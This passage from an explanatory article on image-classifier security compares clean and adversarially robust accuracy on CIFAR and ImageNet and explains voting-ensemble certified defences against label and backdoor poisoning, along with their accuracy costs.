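| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ of 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

These averages include models from as early as 2018, and the ordinary accuracies come from other publications that used their own training recipes. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images as CIFAR-10 but a tenth as many per class, so the long-tail argument may help explain its larger drop in accuracy.

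Among leaderboard entries, which run only to 2024, the most robust CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ attack is 93.6% accurate on clean images and 75.3% accurate under attack. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on clean images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of nearly all image models without adversarial defences to below 10%. If that holds for the best ordinary model, the robust one makes fewer errors overall once attackers alter about 7% to 8% of inputs. This is close to the break-even share for the smaller ResNet, but the two defences address different threats, since adversarial training of this kind doesn't remove backdoors.

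A smaller network is a poor choice for adversarial training. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports that one existing method gave PreActResNet-18, a small network, 81.1% clean accuracy and 50.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. These figures are about 12 and 25 points below those of the large model above, though some of the difference may come from training data and methods. On CIFAR-100, the same method gave the small network 54.1% clean accuracy, compared with 72.9% for the ordinary version in Bunzel's data.

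To defend against poisoning, the developer can train separate models on separate slices of the data and let them vote. This is the method behind the lethal dose conjecture. The usual guarantee assumes that one poisoned example is enough to change a model's vote. Suppose eight of ten models vote for one answer and two for another, and ties go to the original answer. The attacker has to change four votes, so the guarantee covers three poisoned examples.

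*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) improved this guarantee by calculating how many wrong labels it takes to change each model's vote. If each model in the example can withstand 19 changed labels but not 20, the attacker must change 80 labels, and the guarantee rises from three to 79. On CIFAR-10, the median number of changed labels withstood per test image was up to 26.5% higher with ten slices certified this way than with 1,000 slices. A developer may therefore need far fewer models than earlier work suggested, and each can learn from far more data.

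The result is limited because the main experiments used the mathematical equivalent of infinitely wide networks and let the attacker change labels but not images, which rules out planting a trigger. Guarantees against attackers who also alter images still take a lot of computation. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) used 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Some versions of its defence also add random noise to the training images, which lowered accuracy when the data was not poisoned.

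Voting also lowers accuracy because each model sees less data. In Feldman and Zhang's experiments, training on 70% of CIFAR-100 instead of all of it lowered a network's accuracy from 75.9% to 72.3%. The vote may recover some of this, but it also limits the influence of rare examples. If only one training example shows how to classify a rare case, it can change at most one vote, just like a poisoned example, so the system can't rely on it even if a flexible model memorizes it. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe a partial remedy, in which all the models share features learned from the whole set of images without labels. This is safe when the attacker can change only labels, but an attacker who can alter the images could corrupt the shared features and influence every vote.
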